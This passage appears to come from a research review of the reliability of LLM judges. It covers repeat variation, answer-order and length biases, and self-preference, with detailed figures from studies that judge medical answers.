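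Most of these judges' inconsistency comes from answer order, whereas most of it in the worked example was random variation. If a judge scores 0.97 for repetition stability over three runs, two runs of the same prompt should disagree about 6% of the time, but GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench disagreed 18% of the time after a swap. GPT-4o almost never changed its verdict when the prompt stayed the same, but it changed 24% of its verdicts after a swap.

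GPT-4's preference fairness score on MT-Bench was close to zero, so when swapping the two answers changed its verdict, GPT-4 must have favoured the answer shown first about as often as the one shown second.

Shi and colleagues' main finding is that judges are most consistent when one answer is much better than the other. On MT-Bench, the quality gap predicted consistency slightly better than the choice of judge did, but on DevBench the choice of judge mattered far more.

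Part of this relationship comes from how the researchers measured the quality gap. They defined it as the distance between a model's win rate and 50%, and they counted each inconsistent pair as half a win. Inconsistent verdicts therefore pull the win rate towards 50% and make the gap look smaller. If a judge is consistent on 60% of pairs, no model can have a win rate above 80%.

Zheng and colleagues' result for LLaMA-13B is better evidence, because people also tended to dislike that model's answers. The finding is therefore probably right, although the size of the effect is uncertain.

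GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o agreed with one another on just over 70% of the MT-Bench comparisons, or over 85% when ties are excluded. Replacing a retired GPT-4 judge with a newer one would therefore probably change many verdicts on the same answers.

### Running the same comparison again

Three runs per prompt give only a rough idea of how consistently a judge repeats its verdict. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran each comparison 50 times with two smaller, cheaper judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. The 29 questions covered ten categories, and the two answers to each were deliberately close in quality. When the judges scored the answers separately, the averages were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10.

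On average, about 14% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on the same question. The median per question was much lower, at 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini, because a minority of questions raised the average. Each judge had eight questions on which more than 20% of its verdicts differed from the most common one, and on one reasoning question GPT-4.1-mini's most common verdict appeared in only 44% of runs.

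Yagubyan also calculated how many runs a majority vote needs to match the verdict from all 50. One run matched it 86.6% of the time, and 11 runs matched it 95% of the time. The figure of 11 is an average over very different questions. Three runs were enough for the 14 stable questions, while the 15 unstable ones would have needed more than 50. Yagubyan therefore suggests starting with five to ten runs and adding more only where the verdicts are split.

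Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. Setting it to zero cut the share of differing verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining variation to small numerical differences in how OpenAI's servers process requests. Two prompts with the same meaning but different wording led to different majority verdicts in 5 of 20 cases.

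Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found similar instability in judges from other developers. They had three open-weight models judge 761 MT-Bench comparisons three times each. The most stable judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. Unanimity is a stricter test than Yagubyan's, which makes this result look much worse. If two of the three runs agreed in all the remaining cases, Qwen's repetition stability would be about 87%, almost the same as for the two GPT judges.

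These repeated runs did not include a GPT-4 judge, so they show that the problem is common, but not how large it is for GPT-4. Haldar and Hockenmaier also compared remedies on a different task, judging whether a summary was factually consistent with its source. A majority vote over three runs raised each judge's accuracy by one to three percentage points.

They also report that switching off random sampling (setting the temperature to zero) made the judges less accurate. The drops were only 0.2 to 0.7 points, no larger than the normal variation between runs, so they are not a strong reason to avoid that setting.

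### First place or second place

Yagubyan also reported a position bias. GPT-4o-mini preferred answer A on 21 of the 29 questions. If A and B were equally likely to win, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. GPT-4.1-mini preferred A on 17, which could easily happen by chance.

The result for GPT-4o-mini is hard to interpret. Yagubyan acknowledges that GPT-4o-mini wrote all the A answers and GPT-4o all the B answers, so the judge may have favoured its own answers. The paper also describes A as the first answer in the prompt but states that the order was random across runs. If the order was random and "A" always meant the answer by GPT-4o-mini, the 21 majorities do not measure position bias.

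A cleaner test of the same judge found the opposite preference. In *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini compared 1,000 pairs of news summaries in both orders at a temperature of zero. The order affected its judgment of 329 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second both times on 273 of these, chose whichever came first both times on 27, and showed no clear preference for either position on the other 29.

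Zhang and colleagues fitted a model similar to the log-odds formula, with an added term for ties. Their estimate implies an order term of about −1.1 for the first position, so if two summaries were equally good and the judge did not declare a tie, the first would win about 24% of the time.

The same study shows that newer judges can have a much stronger position bias. Order affected 908 pairs for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which chose whichever summary came second both times on 794 of them and whichever came first both times on only one. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, order affected only 142 pairs, and the preference for the second summary was weaker.

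The two GPT-4o-mini studies differed in task, prompt, temperature and answers, so comparing them doesn't show what determines the direction of the position bias. Other experiments isolate some of the possible factors. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 and ChatGPT the same prompt and the same pairs, and the two judges favoured opposite positions, so the model matters. In Shi and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o leaned towards the first answer on both benchmarks, while GPT-4 did so only on the software tasks.

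The names a prompt gives the two assistants can reverse the direction of position bias. With Zheng and colleagues' default prompt, Claude-v1 favoured the first answer on 75% of pairs and never favoured the second. After the researchers renamed the assistants, it favoured the first on 11% and the second on 29%. Much of its apparent preference for the first answer was a preference for the name "Assistant A". Renaming barely affected GPT-4.

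Researchers therefore can't reuse a correction from a published experiment. Adjusting the scores for a preference for the first answer, as a reader of the 2023 papers might do, would have made GPT-4o-mini's bias worse on the news summaries.

### Padding an answer without adding information

The best-known length experiment is also by Zheng and colleagues. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and inserted the rephrased items before the originals, so that five points became ten. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer to the original.

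GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), while GPT-4 failed on 2 (8.7%). GPT-4's failure rate is imprecise with so few answers, but its 95% confidence interval, about 1% to 28%, is still far below the other two judges' rates.

The experiment did not test why GPT-4 did better, but one example suggests a reason. The question was about the central dogma of molecular biology, the principle that cells copy DNA into RNA and use the RNA to make proteins. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 described the padded answer as more comprehensive or more detailed. GPT-4 wrote that this answer described the same two processes twice, and chose the shorter version. All three judges could recognise two identical answers and declare a tie, so GPT-4 probably did better because it was better at recognising a repeated point when the wording changed.

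The repetition was also fairly easy to detect. In that example, the extra items were labelled "Transcription rephrased" and "Translation rephrased", and the originals followed directly below. The judge only had to detect that the list repeated itself, not identify which facts a reader would find useful.

The long ibuprofen answer includes an accurate account of how lisinopril works. The account appears only once, so the judge has no repetition to detect and must consider what the patient needs to know to see that it is unnecessary. GPT-4's low failure rate on repeated lists is weak evidence of how it would handle such an answer.

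In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), models argued for competing answers to a question, and a GPT-4 Turbo judge decided which was right. The researchers told the debaters to write 100, 200 or 300 words and rated them by their wins and losses, as in chess. Ratings rose with word count, and they concluded that the judge favoured longer arguments over shorter, more truthful ones.

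Unlike the repeated lists, the extra words in these debates could contain new points, so some of the advantage may have been deserved.

People often prefer longer answers too. *InspectorRAGet* (2024) reanalysed the MT-Bench verdicts and found a strong correlation between length and win rate for both GPT-4 and the human raters. Better models may write longer answers, or people and GPT-4 may share a bias towards length. The correlation fits both explanations, so it isn't enough to show that GPT-4 overvalues length.

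Shi and colleagues found that the length of the material had very little influence on how sensitive the judges were to the order of the answers. This finding does not show whether length itself affected the judges' verdicts.

Length bias, like position bias, seems to depend on the judge. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies in LLM-as-a-Judge Pipelines*, Soumik (2026) found that it varied between model families, so a correction developed for one company's judge may not suit another's.

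### How close the test questions come to medicine

The questions in these experiments that most resemble a patient's ask for an explanation. Zheng and colleagues found that the judge's verdicts were consistent after the two answers swapped places in 86% of comparisons in both mathematics and coding, but in only 44% in science and 36% in the humanities. In nearly all the inconsistent cases in science and the humanities, the judge favoured whichever answer came first. A question about ibuprofen and lisinopril is probably closer to the science category, where two good answers can select and arrange the facts differently, than to a sum with one correct result.

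Yagubyan found the opposite pattern for repeated runs. On general-knowledge questions, fewer than 5% of the verdicts differed from the most common one, while coding was among the least stable categories. If both patterns hold for medical questions, a GPT-4 judge could give the same verdict on almost every run but change it when the answers are swapped. The evidence is thin, because the two studies used different judges and Yagubyan had only three knowledge questions. Still, it is a reason to use a second run to test the reversed order before using one for an exact repeat.

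The experiments are less informative about the consequences of a wrong verdict. Position consistency counts one conflict when GPT-4's verdict changes after the answers are swapped, whether they are two sound guides to Japanese etiquette or two answers about ibuprofen, only one of which mentions the kidneys. A wrong choice between the guides would matter little, but a wrong choice between the ibuprofen answers could harm a patient.

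The human verdicts in these studies don't fill that gap, since they came mostly from graduate students, AI researchers and crowdworkers, who were not judging medical safety. But a swap test needs no human verdicts, so researchers with two sets of medical answers can measure the order effect for their own judge and prompt before asking a doctor to read them.

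## Order-swap tests on medical answers

In 2024, Hosseini and colleagues ran a swap test on answers to health questions from the public. Two judges, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared 400 pairs of answers several times in each order. Three runs in the same order disagreed in about 4% of cases, while swapping the answers changed the majority verdict in 17%.

### Questions from the public, answers in three sentences

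The questions came from people who used Lavita Medical AI Assist, an online health assistant, between October 2023 and February 2024. The researchers began with 4,271 messages and removed duplicates, non-English text and the site's own sample questions. GPT-4 Turbo then picked out the direct medical questions and corrected their spelling and grammar. After a person checked the selection, the researchers grouped questions with similar meanings and kept one from each group, which left 1,077.

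The judges therefore saw real concerns, but in tidied wording. They also saw each question on its own, even if the user had asked it in the middle of a conversation.

The researchers drew four batches of 100 questions, each with the same mix of basic, intermediate and advanced ones, and used a different pair of models for each batch:

- AlpaCare-13B and BioMistral 7B, two small medical models
- AlpaCare-13B and GPT-4 Turbo
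- Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, and GPT-4o
- Meditron3-70B, a medical model, and Llama 3.1 70B, the general model its developers started from

Every model was told to answer in no more than three sentences, a limit that would exclude the five-paragraph ibuprofen answer but not the short one. This rules out the largest differences in length, so the experiment shows little about how order affects a choice between a brief answer and a very long one.

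The prompt told the judge to "avoid positional biases" and not to let the order or length of the responses influence its decision. The prompt in *Med-RewardBench* (2025), a benchmark for judges of answers about medical images, contains nearly the same lines. The instruction was not enough, but Hosseini and colleagues did not test a prompt without it, so their results don't show whether it helped.

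Each judge compared every pair six times, three in each order, and gave a verdict on each of six criteria in a single reply. With 400 pairs and two judges, that makes 4,800 judgments, each made six times. For each judgment, the researchers took the majority verdict of the three runs in each order and checked whether the two majorities matched.

### Repeating the prompt and swapping the answers

The three runs were not unanimous for 191 of the 4,800 judgments (4.0%) in the original order and 213 (4.4%) in the reversed order. GPT-4o accounted for about two thirds of these cases, so roughly 5.6% of its sets of three runs contained a disagreement. If two of the three runs agreed in each of those sets, its repetition stability was about 98%, close to what Shi and colleagues measured for GPT-4o on general questions.

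After the swap, the majority verdicts conflicted on 811 of the 4,800 judgments (16.9%). GPT-4o had 394 conflicts and Claude had 417, out of 2,400 judgments each.

Random variation alone would make two single runs of GPT-4o on the same prompt disagree about 4% of the time, and majority verdicts should disagree less often. At least three quarters of GPT-4o's conflicts therefore probably come from the order of the answers. Shi and colleagues found the same pattern for GPT-4o on general questions.

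The conflicts were spread unevenly over the six criteria. The percentages in the table are out of 400 judgments per judge.

| Criterion | GPT-4o conflicts | Claude 3.5 Sonnet conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 72 (18.0%) | 76 (19.0%) |
| Helpfulness | 77 (19.3%) | 63 (15.8%) |
| Risk of harm | 54 (13.5%) | 38 (9.5%) |
| Reasoning | 88 (22.0%) | 52 (13.0%) |
| Efficiency | 103 (25.8%) | 181 (45.3%) |
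| Demographic bias | 0 (0%) | 7 (1.8%) |
| All six | 394 (16.4%) | 417 (17.4%) |

Both judges were more consistent on the demographic-bias criterion than on the others. Presumably few of these short answers favoured any demographic group, so a judge could return the same verdict nearly every time. The doctors' votes on this criterion hardly varied either. Without it, GPT-4o's conflict rate rises to 19.7% (394 of 2,000 judgments) and Claude's to 20.5%.

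On the five remaining criteria, GPT-4o's position consistency was thus about 80%. Shi and colleagues found 76% and 80% for an earlier version of GPT-4o on their two general benchmarks. The answers, prompts and verdict options all differed, so the similarity may be partly a coincidence. Still, these results give no evidence that answer order affects GPT-4o's verdicts less when the subject is medicine.

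Efficiency was the least stable criterion for both judges. It covers both missing and unnecessary content, which the researchers had planned to ask about separately until doctors who reviewed the criteria suggested combining them. One answer can leave out less but include more unnecessary content, as the long ibuprofen answer does if it alone contains the warning about diuretics. The judge then has to weigh one answer's omission against the other's padding, and the order of the answers may be enough to decide the verdict.

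Claude's overall figure depends heavily on this one criterion. Claude had more conflicts than GPT-4o in total, but without efficiency and demographic bias it changed a smaller share of its verdicts (14.3%, against 18.2% for GPT-4o), so which judge seems more consistent depends on the criteria included.

Risk of harm is the criterion that matters most to patients. In 54 of 400 pairs, or about one in seven, GPT-4o changed its verdict on which answer was riskier when the order was swapped. This rate is lower than for the other medical criteria, but that may not reflect better judgment. A judge can easily give the same verdict twice when both answers are safe. Many such pairs would lower the overall rate even if the verdicts on dangerous pairs were unstable.

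The six verdicts on a pair are also not independent, because the judge writes them one after another in the same reply. A changed verdict on correctness could carry over to helpfulness and reasoning. GPT-4o had a conflict on efficiency in 103 of the 400 pairs, so at least a quarter of the pairs received a different verdict on some criterion after the swap. Its 394 conflicts across all criteria might fall entirely on those 103 pairs or be spread over nearly all 400.

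### What counts as a conflict

Any change between the four possible verdicts counted as a conflict, including a change to or from a tie, so not every conflict is a reversal. Even a change from "tie" to "neither" would count, although GPT-4 picks no winner in either case.

GPT-4o therefore fully reversed its verdict at most 394 times, and possibly far fewer. Hosseini and colleagues do not separate the two kinds of change. They also do not report whether the judges favoured the first answer or the second, so their results cannot be used to calculate the order term in the log-odds formula or a value for preference fairness. A future study could provide both by publishing a small table of the verdicts in one order against those in the other.

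The published counts combine all four batches, so they don't show which pairs of models produced the conflicts. The average of 19.7% could include a low rate for one pair and a high rate for another. Judges of general answers were least consistent when the competitors were close in quality. If that holds in medicine, most of the conflicts should come from closely matched pairs, perhaps Meditron3-70B and the Llama model it is based on, and fewer from AlpaCare-13B and the much larger GPT-4 Turbo.

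OpenAI's models wrote one of the two answers in half of the pairs. In 100 pairs, GPT-4o was judging an answer by an earlier version of itself, and in another 100 an answer by GPT-4 Turbo. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) is about self-preference in medical evaluation. A swap test can't detect self-preference, because a judge that favours its own model's answer will favour it in both positions. Strong self-preference could even reduce the number of conflicts.

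Hosseini and colleagues applied the conservative tie rule to the conflicts, using "neither" instead of a tie for risk of harm and demographic bias. They then used the same rule to settle disagreements between GPT-4o and Claude, which makes the final verdicts hard to interpret. "Neither" on risk of harm could mean that both judges found no difference in risk or that each picked a different answer as riskier.

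Both judges date from 2024. A newer judge could do better or worse, and the experiment gives no way to predict which.

### Random order in an ophthalmology study

Other medical tests of answer order are hard to find. In *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found that three of 49 studies tested for position bias, but the table with this count does not name them. The experiment by Hosseini and colleagues may be one of the three, since it is among the 49 and tested for position bias. Five of the 49 studies put the answers in random order.

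*Performance of GPT-5 Frontier Models in Ophthalmology Question Answering* (Antaki, Mikhail and colleagues, 2025), one of the pairwise studies in the review, shows the difference between randomising the order of answers and testing its effect. Four OpenAI models answered 260 exam questions on eye medicine and explained their choices. A newer judge than GPT-4, o4-mini, then compared the explanations two at a time. It saw the question and an expert-written explanation, and had to identify the key facts in that explanation before picking a winner or declaring a tie.

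Four models make six pairs, so there were 1,560 comparisons. The researchers randomly assigned the labels A and B in each one to keep position bias from favouring any model. GPT-5's explanations, written at its highest reasoning setting, ranked first, with an estimated strength 1.11 times that of o3's. This corresponds to winning about 52.6% of the untied comparisons between the two models.

Answer order is unlikely to have produced that small lead, since randomizing it over 260 questions leaves only a small imbalance. Sampling error is a bigger concern, and the confidence intervals for the two models overlap.

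The design cannot show how many of o4-mini's verdicts would have changed after a swap, but the saved verdicts could still show whether it favoured one position on average. If order had no effect, the explanation labelled A should win about half of the comparisons that have a winner. With up to 1,560 verdicts, a win rate more than about three percentage points from half would be hard to attribute to chance. Any study that randomises the order could report this win rate without running the judge again.

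Li, Akhtar and colleagues propose a stricter standard, under which a judge should not be used unless its scores vary by less than 5% when the same content appears in a different order. They describe this limit as a starting point that still needs checking on clinical tasks. It applies to scores, not to choices between two answers. If it meant that fewer than 5% of pairwise verdicts could change, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would both have failed, with more than three times that share changing.

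### Requiring the correct answer twice

Position consistency has an obvious gap, which is that a judge can be consistently wrong. Tran, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MedReadCtrl*, describe a rule that closes it. They were evaluating a model that rewrites medical text for different reading levels, and they gave the judge each pair of rewrites in both orders. A pair earns a point only if the judge picks the correct one both times:

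score = pairs judged correctly in both orders ÷ all pairs

A verdict is "correct" here if it matches a reference preference. If a doctor prefers the short ibuprofen answer, the judge must choose A when that answer comes first and B when it comes second. A judge that always chose the first answer would score zero under this rule, although its accuracy averaged over the two orders would be 50%.

Scores under this rule are much lower than ordinary accuracy and need a different baseline. A judge that flipped a coin each time would pick the better answer in both orders on 25% of pairs. In the earlier worked example with independent runs, the judge chose the better answer 59.1% of the time on average but in both orders on only 32.9% of pairs, which is still better than chance.

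A low score can mean that the judge chose the worse answer in both orders or that it changed its verdict when the answers were swapped. Choosing the worse answer twice is an error of judgment that swapping cannot remove, while a changed verdict comes from order or random variation. Reporting the two shares separately would show how often each happened.

The rule also gives no credit when a doctor considers two answers equally good and the judge declares a tie in both orders, because the formula requires the judge to name a different position in each order. That could be a serious drawback for short medical answers, where two models often give the same advice.

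Tran and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5 Turbo as judges, not GPT-4. The judges' overall preferences on medical text were 60.0% for the team's own model and 37.1% for GPT-4, but these figures do not show how often a verdict changed with the order. The study contributes the scoring rule but does not measure position bias.

### Newer judges and hospital discharge summaries

Newer models can be sensitive to order too, at least on clinical documents. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, tested six judges on 35 pairs of German discharge summaries. In each pair, a person wrote one summary and the AI model Qwen3-235B wrote the other. The judges compared the two summaries on five criteria, in both orders and with three runs each.

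All six judges were open-weight models, which a hospital can run on its own computers without sending patient data to an outside company. One of them, gpt-oss-120b, comes from OpenAI, but none belongs to the GPT-4 family. The summaries were also written for clinicians rather than in reply to a patient's question. For both reasons, the results are only indirect evidence about GPT-4 as a judge of medical answers.

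The share of votes that reversed after the swap ranged from 17% for a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B to 34% for medgemma-27b, a Google model with extra medical training. These judges rarely declared a tie, so nearly all the changes were from one summary to the other. GPT-4o's 16.4% in the 2024 experiment included changes to and from ties, so even the most consistent of the newer judges may have reversed its choice more often than GPT-4o did.

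Some of these reversals were probably random, since several of the judges varied noticeably between runs of the same prompt, unlike GPT-4o in the earlier study. With only 35 pairs of summaries, the exact percentages are also uncertain.

The judges' accuracy suggests that they favoured the first summary, some strongly and others barely. The clinicians preferred the human-written summary in most comparisons, and every judge matched the clinicians' majority more often when that summary came first. When it moved to second place, accuracy fell from 54% to 30% for medgemma-27b, but only from 50% to 48% for gpt-oss-120b. When comparing news summaries, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 had leaned towards the second one.

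Pakull and colleagues also concluded that the judges preferred machine-written text, partly because verdicts reversed towards the AI summary far more often than towards the human one (32% versus 2% for medgemma-27b). This evidence is weaker than it looks, because every reversal favours the human summary in one order and the AI summary in the other. Its direction therefore depends on which order the researchers count from. If they counted from the order with the human summary first, a reversal "towards the AI" means that the judge chose the first summary both times. That would be position bias, and the drop in accuracy fits this explanation. A real preference for machine-written text would show up mainly in the verdicts that stayed the same after the swap.

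Medgemma-27b, the only one of the six judges with additional medical training, had the highest reversal rate, so a medical model should not be assumed to be a more consistent judge. It was also one of the two smallest models. The other, Magistral-Small, reversed about 29% of its votes, so size may explain more of the problem than training does.

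## Studies of answer length in medical evaluation

The effect of an answer's length is harder to test than the effect of its position, because changing the length usually changes the content too. Researchers in medical evaluation have tried several ways to separate the two, mostly in 2026. Their judges were largely newer than GPT-4 and usually scored or ranked answers instead of choosing between two.

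### Long answers to the wrong question

*The Unreliable Judges* (Alvarez-Arenas, Jimenez-Carretero and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a judge can reward length for its own sake. The study compared how 71 human experts and six LLMs evaluated free-text answers, some written by people and some by AI. The LLMs' scores correlated with an answer's length and the variety of its vocabulary, but the experts' scores did not.

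The experts did not score the long answers higher, as they should have if those answers were better. On the general questions of MT-Bench, both GPT-4 and the human raters tended to favour longer answers, so the difference between the two was harder to see.

A correlation between length and score can have other explanations. AI answers are often longer than human ones, so a judge that scored them higher for their tone would also appear to favor length. The researchers therefore intervened in the judge itself. Each layer of an LLM computes lists of numbers, called hidden states, which determine what it writes next. Researchers can look for a direction in these numbers that tracks a property such as verbosity, then shift the numbers along it while the judge processes the same text. This method is called steering. Because the answer stays the same, it can't explain a change in the score.

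From these tests, Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues concluded that verbosity was "a major causal driver" of the judges' preference for AI-written answers. But a direction that tracks verbosity may also track things that tend to accompany it, such as thoroughness or a formal tone. Steering also requires a model's weights, so outside researchers can't repeat the experiment on GPT-4.

Their other test needs no access to the judge's internals. They shuffled the answers so that each one appeared under a question it did not address. For example, the five-paragraph ibuprofen answer might appear under a question about hearing loss. Short answers lost their high scores, as they should, but long answers still scored high.

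The useful content of long answers does not easily explain this result. A warning about the kidneys may justify a longer answer for a patient taking lisinopril, but it does not help a person with hearing loss. Some long answers may have touched on the new question by accident, but that would hardly justify a high score.

The long answers seem to have kept their credit for relevance after the shuffle, which a simple bonus for length would not explain. If a judge added a fixed amount for length and a separate amount for relevance, both the long and the short answer would lose the credit for relevance, and the long one would only score somewhat higher. Subtracting a fixed amount for length, as the length-controlled win rate does, would therefore not correct this error.

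The shuffled answers were scored rather than compared in pairs, and pairwise verdicts might differ. A judge that sees a short, relevant answer beside a long, irrelevant one is much more likely to notice the mismatch. Real comparisons also seldom include an answer to the wrong question. The experiment shows that length can outweigh relevance, but not how often length determines the verdict between two relevant answers.

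### Ranking eight answers to physicians' questions

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, measured how answer length related to the rankings of eight recent models. They used 620 questions that practising US physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering service. The questions were about patient care decisions in 30 specialties. Two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered every question in the role of the relevant specialist, producing 4,960 answers.

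The same eight models then acted as judges. For each question, a judge saw all eight answers without the models' names, in a random order drawn separately for each judge and question. It scored every answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. It also ranked the answers from best to worst, with no ties, and the ranking did not have to follow the scores.

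Doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places in the ranking (95% confidence interval 1.20 to 1.43) and 0.59 points in the rubric score. The researchers compared answers to the same question rated by the same judge, and controlled for each answer's position and the model that wrote it, so the tendency of better models to write more does not fully explain the result.

Longer responses also tended to rank higher in simulated consultations. The eight models played the doctor in 200 teaching cases, with another model as the patient, and the judges assessed the doctor's side of each conversation after two, four, six and eight turns. Doubling the length was associated with a gain of 1.66 places after two turns and between 2.70 and 3.00 places after four, six and eight turns.

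These figures are associations, because nobody lengthened an answer while keeping its content the same. Adjusting for which model wrote an answer doesn't remove the advantage that a model's more thorough answers have over its less thorough ones, and the length-controlled win rate has the same limitation.

Three of the five criteria also give a judge a reason to reward longer answers. Completeness favours answers that cover more, while source quality and verifiability favour answers with references, which add length. The criteria are unlikely to fully explain a preference for longer answers, though, because when the judges ranked the answers to 100 of the questions on overall quality alone, they agreed with their earlier rankings on 91.5% of pairs.

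Ansari and colleagues had not completed their physician review, so there is no expert ranking against which to check whether the longer answers deserved their ranks. They also ran each judging condition only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

### From eight places to a choice between two

A rank in a list of eight can be turned into a win rate. An answer in first place beats all seven rivals, one in eighth place beats none, and each place gained adds one win:

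implied win rate = (8 − rank) ÷ 7

A gain of 1.31 places therefore raises the share of rivals that an answer beats by 1.31 ÷ 7, or about 19 percentage points, for example from 50% to about 69%.

This is an average over rivals of very different strength, so it would not apply to every pair. Extra length may help an answer beat a close competitor but not a much better one. The two Qwen models had average ranks of 6.52 and 6.99, while the other six models had average ranks between 1.89 and 4.62, so many of the pairs in each list were unevenly matched.

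The task also differs, because a judge given eight answers must process far more text and may rely more on a quick impression of thoroughness. With two answers, it can compare them point by point, which may show that the longer one adds little. But an answer's length may also stand out more when there is only one other answer. Only an experiment that uses both formats could show whether the length effect is larger or smaller with two answers.

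The figure of 1.31 places per doubling of length also may not hold for very unequal answers. The short ibuprofen answer has 35 words and the long one about 300, which is roughly three doublings. That would imply a difference of about four places out of a possible seven, but the relationship may flatten well before then.

### Self-preference in the same rankings

Ansari and colleagues designed their study mainly to measure self-preference. They compared the rank that a judge gave its own model's answer with the average rank that the other seven judges gave the same answer:

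self-preference = average rank from the other judges − rank from its own judge

A positive result means the judge ranked the answer closer to first than the other judges did. Both terms refer to the same answer, so its quality and length are the same in each. Writing good answers is therefore not enough for a model to be counted as preferring its own.

On average, judges ranked their own model's answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). Doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of about the same size. The figure was still 1.22 after adjusting for each answer's position in the list, as expected when the order is random.

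The two OpenAI judges showed by far the largest effects. The win rates from the other judges in the table are approximate because they come from converting one place to one seventh of the win rate.

| Judge | Self-preference (places) | Win rate of its answers, by its own ranking | Win rate of the same answers, by the other judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 89.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | 93.7% | 62.0% |
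| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 | 73.7% | 56.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 99.4% | 85.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | 30.2% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 56.8% | 47.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 | 59.8% | 50.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 18.8% | 14.2% |

The other judges rated GPT-5.6 Sol's answers slightly below average, but Sol ranked them above those of nine in ten rivals. A study that used Sol as its only judge would have reported a clear victory for Sol. Claude Opus 5 had an even higher win rate when it was the judge, but the other judges also ranked its answers first, so most of that win rate was deserved.

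In rubric scoring, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, yet still ranked them above nearly everyone else's. It was presumably strict with all answers. General strictness doesn't affect a ranking, because a ranking only compares answers with each other, and it shouldn't affect a pairwise verdict either.

The main experiment hid the models' names, which is a common precaution. When the researchers revealed the names on 200 questions, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places, so the judges were evidently responding to something in the answers themselves. A pairwise prompt that calls two chatbots "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" would leave most of this effect in place.

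Average self-preference ranged from 0.91 places in radiology to 1.54 in family medicine, but the variation between specialties was not statistically significant. Self-preference was smaller in the simulated consultations, at 0.53 to 0.62 places depending on the number of turns.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra are successors to the GPT-4 family, so their results may not apply to it. Those results are still a reason for caution about the 2024 swap test by Hosseini and colleagues, in which GPT-4o judged pairs that often included an OpenAI model's answer.

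### Telling length, style and self-preference apart

A judge that favors long answers can appear to prefer its own, even when every judge sees the same answers. Suppose one judge moves an answer up one place whenever it is twice the usual length, while the other judges ignore length. If its own answers are that long, it will rank them one place higher than the other judges do. It would do the same for any other model's answers of that length, so the difference comes from length bias rather than self-preference.

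Ansari and colleagues checked whether self-preference was stronger for longer answers, as this explanation predicts. With each doubling of length, self-preference fell by 0.54 places on the physicians' questions but rose by 0.24 to 0.33 places in the consultations, so length alone doesn't explain both sets of results. The decrease may be partly because a long answer that every judge ranks near first can't rise much higher when its own model is the judge.

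Style is a more plausible explanation. A model tends to have its own habits of organising, phrasing and formatting answers and citing evidence, and as a judge it may rate answers that share them more highly. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) identifies writing style as one influence on self-preference in general evaluation. An extra paragraph of safety advice makes an answer longer, but it could also be a feature of style and make the answer better.

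Studies also differ in what they mean by "self-preference". Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues use it for LLM judges favouring AI-written answers over human ones, while Ansari and colleagues use it for a judge favouring its own model over other models. In the comparison with human experts, neither the experts nor the LLMs could reliably tell which answers came from AI. The LLMs still favoured AI answers, so they didn't need to recognise the author.

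Poor judgment can also look like self-preference. A judge that can't answer a question itself may choose unpredictably between two wrong answers, and some of those choices will favour its own answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* compares such verdicts with the same judge's verdicts on another model's answers. Against that baseline, only 51% of the earlier examples of self-preference remained statistically significant, although these accounted for 89.6% of the total effect.

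Researchers could separate the effects of style and length by changing one at a time. A second model could rewrite an answer in its own style at the same length, and clinicians could check that the medical content was unchanged. If a judge's ranking changed with the style, length could not be the reason. Ansari and colleagues kept each answer fixed and changed only the judge. This rules out answer quality as the reason for differences between verdicts, but any difference in the judges' preferences could still explain them.

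### Asking the same model for a longer answer

Another approach is to ask the same model for several versions of an answer. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max 284 short clinical scenarios and 122 cases built around real laboratory reports, all in Chinese. The prompt asked for a concise but complete interpretation, asked for a detailed one, or did not mention length.

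The instructions worked. DeepSeek's median answer grew from about 506 characters to 1,905, and Qwen's from about 824 to 2,519.

The judge, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, graded each answer separately, checking whether it included each point on a list that physicians had written for that case. The score was the share of available points the answer earned, but any safety-critical error, such as misusing a diagnostic threshold, reduced the score for that case to zero.

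Scores rose with answer length for both models on both kinds of case. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average increase was 0.058 per 1,000 characters, and the four separate estimates ranged from 0.042 to 0.079. At the average rate, moving from a concise to a detailed answer would raise the score by about 0.08 for DeepSeek and 0.10 for Qwen.

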